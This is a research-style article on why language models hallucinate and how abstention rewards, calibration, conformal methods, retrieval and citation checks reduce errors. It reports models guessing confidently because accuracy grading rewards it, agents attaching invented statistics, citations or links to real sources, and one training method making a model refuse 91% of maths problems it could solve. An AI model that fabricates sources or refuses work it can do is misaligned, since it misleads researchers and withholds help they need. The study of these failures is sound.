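Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe trained on labelled statements may find a property other than truth that the true statements in its training set share. "Most people believe this" and "reliable websites contain this" would both fit many of the same labels. The probe could therefore detect what a model represents as popular rather than as true, and better accuracy alone would not rule this out.

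Training a probe on common misconceptions can separate truth from popularity, because the true statement is then the less popular one. Separating truth from expert consensus is harder, since researchers usually take their labels from experts. For established facts, the difference hardly matters to a reader, but it does matter in research that tests whether experts are right. A probe that tracks consensus would not flag a widely accepted finding that later turns out to be false.

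### A circuit for familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model comes to answer a question or decline to. They built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how features affect each other, then tested these findings by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

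Researchers found that features for declining to answer are active by default when the model they studied acts as an assistant. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities, which suppress the refusal. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers switched on the known-entity features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

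The circuit can also misfire when no one interferes with it. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The model declined the same request about a less famous researcher.

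This signal separates known from unknown names. But researchers care about whether the model has the answer, and the signal fails Nozick's test on that question because a famous name activates it either way. People who ask about the minor papers of well-known scientists are especially exposed to this error.

The evidence comes from one older model. The Anthropic team reported that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other mechanisms may also affect whether a model answers.

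### Comparing several answers

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a method that does not require access to a model's activations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), they ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. A language model makes these judgements. If $P(g)$ is the probability of group $g$, the semantic entropy is

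$$-\sum_g P(g)\ln P(g)$$

Suppose a model answers a question about trial dropouts ten times, giving 14 five times, 12 three times and 9 twice. Treated as probabilities, these shares have an entropy of about 1.03. If all ten answers are 14, however they are worded, the entropy is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

The method separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and measuring entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69. At 0.79, a random wrong answer still looks more reliable than a random right one about a fifth of the time.

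The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers are 14 and the true number is 12, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, and they exclude consistent errors such as those learned from false training text. Comparing several models may not expose these errors either, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer.

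### What a model encodes and what it says

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, then used them to choose among many answers to the same question. For some questions, the model nearly always answered wrongly, but the probe could pick out a rare correct answer. A measure of consistency would have scored the wrong answer higher. The probes did not transfer well between datasets.

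In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted a model's activations, as it wrote its answers, along directions that probes had linked to truth. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a small chat model, without teaching it any facts. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful.

These results show that, on simple, well-documented matters, models encode information that separates true statements from false ones, and that changing this information changes what they write. This contradicts the premise that a text predictor has no connection to truth. The premise is more accurate as a claim about what models say, because plain text generation doesn't guarantee that an answer will use this information. It also holds for rare facts that a model never learned and for mistakes that most writers share.

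Better training might therefore correct the essay about Aristotle and Galileo, because the model already has the dates. It could not supply the number of dropouts in a trial missing from the model's training data, but it could make the model report that it lacks this information.

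## Training models to admit uncertainty

Whether a model admits uncertainty depends partly on what its developers reward. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model built to do well on them should always guess rather than write "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right once in 365 times, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues think this is why hallucinations persist after post-training, since leaderboards that rank models by accuracy give developers a reason to build models that guess.

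Suppose that abstaining earns $t$ points instead, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1. Answering now pays only if $p>t$. A grader can get the same effect by giving nothing for abstaining and subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score of an answer is then $p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

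OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each, show how much this matters. Its model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The table applies different penalties to these results, in points per 100 questions:

| Threshold ($t$) | Penalty per error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
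|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini wins only if errors are almost free. Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the ranking. But at a penalty of one point, even the more cautious model does worse than a program that never answers, because fewer than half of the answers it gave were right.

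### Stating the penalty in the question

The table is slightly unfair because it applies penalties that weren't stated in the questions. A model can't adjust to an unstated penalty, and the behaviour that suits $t=0.2$ is wrong for $t=0.75$. If the question includes the rule (a wrong answer loses three points, "I don't know" loses none), there is one right policy, and the same model can serve users who tolerate different error rates.

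Stating the penalty also allows a new test, in which an examiner asks the same questions under several penalties and checks whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether more than a share $t$ of its remaining answers are right. The model doesn't have to state a probability, but it must still be able to tell a 70% chance from an 80% one, and an instruction can't give it that ability.

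Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, not just add a few special tests for hallucination. They expect a good hallucination test to have little effect as long as hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

### Abstaining when two answers disagree

A model can abstain more often without new training. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared two answers to each question and counted a disagreement as an abstention.

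For Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The comparison therefore removed about 29 answers per 100 questions, 19 of them wrong and 10 right. About 13% of the remaining answers were wrong, down from 28%.

This method lowers the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard by ten points. If errors are penalized, it scores higher once the penalty for each error exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 34%. So anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a one-in-three chance of being right should prefer the version that compares two answers. On the remaining 9% of questions, the two answers agreed but were wrong, and a third or fourth sample would catch only some of these errors.

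### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also put the penalty into post-training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward, which gave −1 for an abstention as well as a wrong answer.

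The training method has the model write several responses to the same question and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both earn −1 under the binary reward, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, either reward raises that answer's likelihood the most.

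Wei and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on four. These are the average results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The documents were retrieved texts placed in its input, and the unanswered share is what remains after right and wrong answers:

| Training | Without documents: right / wrong / unanswered | With documents: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% / 53% / 15% | 38% / 54% / 8% |
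| Binary reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 52% / 48% / 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31% / 21% / 49% | 44% / 19% / 37% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about grading. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half. Without documents, the model left about half of the questions unanswered.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $r$, answering pays when $2p-1>r$, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. On the set used for training, with documents, the results moved in the expected direction:

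| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for admitting uncertainty because it gave the largest difference between right and wrong answers. This is unsurprising because that measure subtracts one point per error, which is the same trade-off that a reward of 0 teaches. If each error loses three points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores better. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

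### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that only answers or abstains has one threshold built in. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, so that readers can set a threshold of their own. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$a-(q-a)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a measure forecasters have long used. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. The highest expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

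The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, would not work here. It also rewards honest confidence, but the model would get $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$ on average for an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right. It would get 0 for writing nonsense with a confidence of zero, so it would do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked what it needed. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

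| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second model's calibration errors, 0.37 and 0.46, match its shares of wrong answers, as they would if it claimed complete certainty every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

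On unfamiliar questions, however, confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A well-calibrated model may also be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to check. In this experiment, a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, so checking only low-confidence answers would catch some errors but miss many.

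### Choosing an error rate in advance

Conformal methods turn any measure of confidence into a bound on the error rate, even if it is badly calibrated. The user first collects $n$ questions with known answers and has the model answer them. The user then picks a confidence threshold, below which the system abstains. For an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold has to satisfy

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers above the threshold}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

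With 999 questions and $\alpha=0.05$, the user takes the lowest threshold that lets through no more than 49 wrong answers. If the next question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Even if the system gets it wrong, the threshold lets through at most 50 wrong answers in 1,000, so the chance that it lets through a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%. This bound holds regardless of how the model works.

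Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied this idea in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), measuring a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agree. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted it to longer texts in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their system splits a text into claims and deletes the least certain ones until the chosen guarantee holds. They reached guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

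The guarantee is "elimination to a threshold", meaning that wrong answers stay below a set share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers half the questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, 10% of its answers are wrong. The limit applies to the average across questions, so a system that is reliable on textbook chemistry can meet it while failing badly on a small number of questions about recent trials. The guarantee also no longer holds if the kinds of questions change, as they often do in research.

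A model with a weak confidence measure can still meet the bound on errors, but it has to leave more questions unanswered. Suppose a model is wrong on 28% of questions and its confidence measure is pure noise. To keep wrong answers under 5% of all questions, it could answer only about 18% of them, and it would withhold right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

### How current models do without search

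Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. Models get no search engine or other tools. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

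The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is one point. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth.

People often misread the benchmark's "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and in the same passage gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. That definition can't be correct, because right and wrong answers would then add up to 142%. The model actually got about 40% of all questions wrong.

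The highest scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 for that model, and a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 at 20 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) adds their hallucination rates. On an edition that includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis puts Astra first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 43. The table shows models for which at least two of the four figures are available. The others follow by arithmetic and are approximate:

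| Model | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 13 | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 26 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the index rose by 38 points. About 31 of those came from more right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones. When Fable 5.1 doesn't know the answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than Claude 4.1 Opus was. Better scores here mostly reflect models that know more, not models that abstain better. (Artificial Analysis now labels the test version 1.1, so small differences between early and late scores may come from changes to the test.)

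Fable 5.1 made more errors than Opus 4.7, which did not fully answer about a third of the questions. Fable 5.1 still scores higher on the index because the index subtracts only one point per error. Opus 4.7 would score higher if the penalty were above roughly five points, which suits a reader who wants to be more than about 83% sure of an answer.

MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate on the newer leaderboard, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines nearly everything. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in the language, while one with limited ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

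Newer models do not always make fewer errors. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Accuracy also rose, from 47% to 59%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. This fits the grading argument but doesn't prove that grading was the cause.

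### Incentives or architecture

Some critics think that better incentives cannot solve the problem at all. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, build on their view that a transformer can only continue text:

1. A transformer has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing something. A low probability means only that similar text was rare.
2. So "I don't know" is just another phrase, which the model produces when the context resembles training examples that contained it.
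3. So rewards can change how often the phrase appears, but cannot teach a model to use it when it lacks the answer.

A proposed external check, called a Licensing Oracle, compares each claim with a structured database and a set of rules, and makes the model abstain if the claim does not pass. In tests on questions about philosophers and American rivers, no false answer got through.

The argument is partly misdirected, since Kalai and colleagues also trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining and blame incentives for their persistence. Step 1 conflicts with evidence that models have internal signals of whether they recognise a name or have answered correctly. Step 2 is harmless as long as the model uses the phrase when it lacks the answer.

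Step 3 implies that if rewards change only how often a model abstains, the new abstentions should fall on right and wrong answers alike. The results of Wei and colleagues can test this. Without documents, the Llama model answered about 85% of the questions before training and got 32% of all questions right. After training, it answered about 52%. If it had dropped answers at random, it would still have got about 19% of all questions right. It got 31% right, so nearly all of the answers it dropped were wrong.

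The trained model also abstained more often on harder questions. With documents, it declined to answer 24% of the questions in the main test set but 84.5% of those in a hard subset, for which almost no method found the answer. The model trained with a binary reward was wrong on nearly all of that subset. The pattern also held on question sets that the researchers had not used for training. Without documents, the abstaining model declined about a quarter of the questions in NaturalQuestions and about three quarters of those in MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions require several steps.

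Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the model has learned surface cues for difficulty, such as long questions with many clauses. That may explain some of the difference between the two sets. But a model that uses such cues to pick out questions it cannot answer has the ability that step 3 rules out. Ackermann and Emanuilov report in *Incentives or Ontology?* that false answers persist in models prompted or fine-tuned to abstain, but they give no error rates for such models.

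The claim that rewards alone never bring errors to zero is better supported. The trained Llama model was still wrong on 15.5% of the hard subset, and the calibration reward left a large gap on unfamiliar questions. The Licensing Oracle does reach zero errors, but only because it blocks any statement its database cannot confirm. Kalai and colleagues used a similar question-answering program to show that hallucination is avoidable, so both sides agree that such a system makes no false statements. Neither system could comment on a finding that is not yet in its database.

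### The price in unanswered questions

Abstention replaces false statements with omissions, but as a model becomes more careful, it loses more right answers for each error it avoids. In the experiment on abstention rewards, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost 1.1 right answers, or about one for every seven errors avoided. Raising it again to 0.5 removed only 3.6 more errors and lost 6.1 more right answers.

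Careless training can teach a model to abstain on problems it can solve. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method, R-Tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, trained the model to answer "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the resulting model abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, whereas the original model had solved 83%. The three-way reward did not have this effect, and the model trained with it solved slightly more of these problems than the original.

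An omission usually does a researcher less harm than an error, because it is visible. A researcher who reads "I don't know" can look the answer up, but one who is given a confident wrong number may build on it for months. However, the facts a well-trained model omits are mostly rare ones, such as the number of patients who dropped out of a small trial, and many scientists use the model to find those facts. Reducing both these omissions and the errors requires giving the model the paper that contains the answer.

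## Finding, citing and summarising sources

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a model's input before it answers. It can supply facts that training left out, such as the number of dropouts in a small trial. But it can also introduce new errors, for example when the system misses the right paper or cites the wrong one for a correct claim.

### From question to cited report

*Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScholar, which finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer that cites them. A deep research agent searches, reads and writes over many steps to produce a long report.

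Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three leading open-source agents, called AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several models. Searchers retrieve web pages and shorten them, researchers combine the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the final report. Each step can prevent some errors and introduce others:

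| Step | Error it can prevent | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Answers from missing or outdated memories | Relevant papers that no query finds |
| Choosing what to read | Claims that rest on irrelevant results | Relevant papers that the agent skips |
| Reading | Details recalled wrongly | Misread numbers and lost qualifications |
| Drafting | One-sided answers from a single source | Statements that no source makes |
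| Citing | Claims that a reader cannot trace | Links to invented or unrelated works |

### Searching and choosing

An agent with a search tool does not always use it. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three openly available models access to ten biomedical search tools and asked them open research questions. DeepSeek-V4 answered 31.3% of the main question set without searching. On a harder set, the share was 62% for DeepSeek-V4, 65% for GLM-5.1 and 22% for Qwen3.6. Without a search, the models could only decline to answer or write from memory.

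Access to the tools did not clearly help either. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer 59.6% of the time with tools and 55.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a model graded these answers against a checklist of points such as admitting that a treatment remains unproven. GPT-5.5 may have been able to meet many of these points from memory, so the result is weak evidence about whether tools help with looking up a patient count.

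In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven deep research agents for up to 20 experimental papers from before 2005 on how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. They checked the results against the 19 source papers for a table in a 2006 review. Over five runs, Claude Opus 4.8 found an average of 53.7% of these, or about ten papers. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, an agent built for literature searches, found 29.5%. Opus 4.8's results ranged from 37% to 74% across runs, so a researcher who runs it once cannot know how much is missing.

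The agents may have found relevant papers that the review left out, so these figures measure agreement with one expert list. But the search was easier than most in one respect, because the list was already in print and an agent that found the review could have worked through its references. In an earlier evaluation, which Romanov and colleagues cite, Clark and colleagues (2025) found that searches with language models missed 68% to 96% of relevant studies.

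Access probably explains part of the gap. Of the real papers the seven agents cited, 63% were free to read, compared with 91% for Edison. Agents also found far fewer papers without a library login in the earlier test on the Spanish plume. OpenScholar's collection is entirely open access, so OpenScholar cannot retrieve a paper that exists only behind a paywall.

Models without a search tool also favour open-access and highly cited papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten models write references from memory. Of the papers Naser could confirm existed, 77% to 92% were open access, depending on the model, compared with roughly half of the literature. The median confirmed paper had at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. A literature review that relies on these models may therefore leave out little-known work even if all its references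 are correct.

### Reading and summarising

Mistakes become much rarer when a model has only one document to summarise. Hirsch and colleagues ran the three agents on 20 research tasks and sampled up to about 200 sentences from each role. GPT-5 mini checked each sentence against the material that its writer had received. A mistake could be an unsupported statement or a missing citation. (On a sample of 50 sentences, the automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.)

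In MS-Agent's summaries of single documents, 0.9% of sentences contained a mistake. The figure was 14.9% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together, and 62.0% of its sentences contained a mistake. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the low rate for MS-Agent fits Kalai and Vempala's view that models need not misreport documents they are given.

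Summaries can also distort a source more subtly, by overgeneralising its findings. If a drug reduced pain in 60 adults over six weeks, the summary "the drug reduces pain" turns one result into a general rule by omitting the group and the period. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in chatbots' summaries as in human ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

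An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of human summaries overgeneralised (an invented figure), a ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, not 97%. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, they analysed 4,900 summaries, and models overgeneralised about twice as often when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. This is a problem for researchers, who might expect asking for accuracy to help.

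All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued. The 0.9% for MS-Agent is inconclusive because an automatic judge may accept a summary that drops a qualification.

### Extracting data

A systematic review needs exact values from each paper and the conditions under which they were measured. Romanov and colleagues gave seven chatbots 18 of the papers on calcium binding and a detailed prompt written by an expert. For each of 39 experimental conditions, the models had to extract seven details, including the species, the temperature, the type of troponin preparation and the strength of the binding. The researchers repeated every extraction five times.

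GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of these right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The other four models averaged 86.4%. The models made few errors on the binding values, and GPT-5.5 got 99.5% of them right. But the seven models together identified the type of preparation correctly only 80.7% of the time, since a reader often has to work it out from the methods section. A correct value listed with the wrong preparation is still an error, and it is hard to spot in a spreadsheet.

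Scores varied widely between papers and between runs, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.7 scored 0% on a paper from 1987 on which Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Two of the papers existed only as scanned images, and text-recognition software had garbled the exponents in their numbers. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% in the other four. The models also returned a lot of unrequested material, which a researcher would have to sort through. GPT-5.5 produced 2.7 extra rows for every row in the answer key.

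People also make mistakes when extracting data. When nearly all the models disagreed with the published table, the table was sometimes wrong. Romanov and colleagues found several such mistakes, including a wrong conversion factor and an incorrect temperature, and corrected them before scoring. This was sensible, but it probably favours the models slightly, because the comparison would not have revealed mistakes that the models shared with the table.

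A second experiment allows a rough estimate of human error. Two reviewers with PhD-level training judged whether ten papers on brain organoids (small clusters of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) met 23 reporting criteria. They disagreed on 20.9% of the 230 judgements. If every yes-or-no question has a right answer, one reviewer was wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates average at least 10%. That assumption is doubtful for the vaguer criteria. The models agreed with a reviewer 81.1% of the time on average, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (79.1%).

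Disagreement between runs of the same model was a useful warning of error. When all five runs gave the same answer, it matched the reviewers' shared judgement 93.2% of the time. The majority answer matched 65.0% of the time when the runs split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two. Asking five different models once each worked better than asking one model five times (93.3% against 89.2%), even though different models share some of their mistakes.

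Accuracy fell sharply when the agents had to find the papers as well. The best agent recovered only 39.9% of the data, even with its five runs pooled. Most of the loss probably came from papers and conditions that the agents never found. When they found a condition and reported a binding value, the value was within a factor of two of the correct one in 84% to 89% of cases.

### Drafting from notes

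A researcher model in a deep research agent has to combine several documents, and many unsupported statements arise at this step. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 70.8% of the researcher's sentences, and 79% of these mistakes were statements unsupported by its input. More than half of the researcher's sentences therefore went beyond its sources. The orchestrator, which writes the final report, made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, and most of them concerned citations. AI-Q uses a stronger model for the orchestrator, which may explain the difference.

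Yet when Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports, they attributed 84.7% of them to the orchestrator. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. Another is the tracing method, which works backwards from a sentence in the report and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator copies it without a citation, the error counts only against the orchestrator.

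The other two systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were unsupported statements.

### Whether the cited work exists

A cited work must exist and support the claim it is cited for. In early tests, language models often cited works that did not exist. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder that Naser reviews, GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%.

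Rates of invented citations depend heavily on the test. Naser also cites a mental-health study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. According to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time in the OpenScholar experiments, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. Nature Asia also reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than experts' about 50% to 70% of the time. However, Asai and colleagues caution that such systems cannot fully automate a literature review.

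In the newer audit, Naser compared 69,557 references written without a search tool with three bibliographic databases. The share without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the unmatched references were real papers with distorted details, though Naser calls them all hallucinations. With a looser matching standard, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%.

Only 6.0% of the unmatched references resembled nothing in the databases, and another 4.7% loosely resembled a real work. Together these made up about 4.5% of all references. Most of the other unmatched references were false statements rather than fabricated citations.

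Newer models were not always better. Among developers' smaller, cheaper models, the share of unmatched references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Agreement between models was a good sign that a reference was real. Only 16.5% of titles produced by a single model had a match, compared with 95.6% of titles produced by three or more.

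### Dead and invented links

Search tools reduce invention but do not end it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web links from ten commercial systems, all with models from 2024 or 2025. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were invented, and between 5.4% and 18.5% did not open. (The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links for this test, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.)

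The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied would also count as invented. For some systems, most of the dead links were to pages that had once existed. The share was about 65% for OpenAI's deep research agent. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models sometimes made up an address instead of copying one from a search result.

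The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. Almost all of this difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures need some caution, since the tool could not determine the status of about 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were invented, which is impossible if only 0.6% failed to open. A smaller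 model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

### Correct details in a reference

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* examines the accuracy of references written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search. Each model received the titles and author names for 931 papers and had to write a full bibliographic record for each paper. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were entirely correct.

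These errors cluster, partly because a model sometimes describes a different paper and so gets the authors, title and venue all wrong together. The test covered about eight fields per record, and if mistakes fell on them at random, only about 23% of the records would be fully correct.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for popular older ones. The models may have relied on memory even though they could search, or the search engines may not have indexed the newest papers yet. When the models revised their answers against records that a program had copied from bibliographic databases, the share of fully correct answers rose considerably, to 78.3%. The revisions rarely made correct details wrong.

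### Whether the cited work supports the claim

Jeong applied both tests to the same citations. GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 gave 4,863 identifiers for papers and clinical trials, and only about 35 of them (0.7%) did not exist. GLM-5.1 then served as a judge and read the titles and abstracts of the real ones. Of 4,649 citations, 15.9% did not support their claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 37.4% supported it fully. (Elsewhere in the paper, Jeong puts partial support at 28.1%.)

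The 15.9% figure is an estimate by one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations and estimated 10.6%. When a judge had the full text of 149 papers instead of the abstracts, the figure was 16.1%. Non-experts who checked a sample found fewer unsupported citations than the models did, and no experts have checked the verdicts yet.
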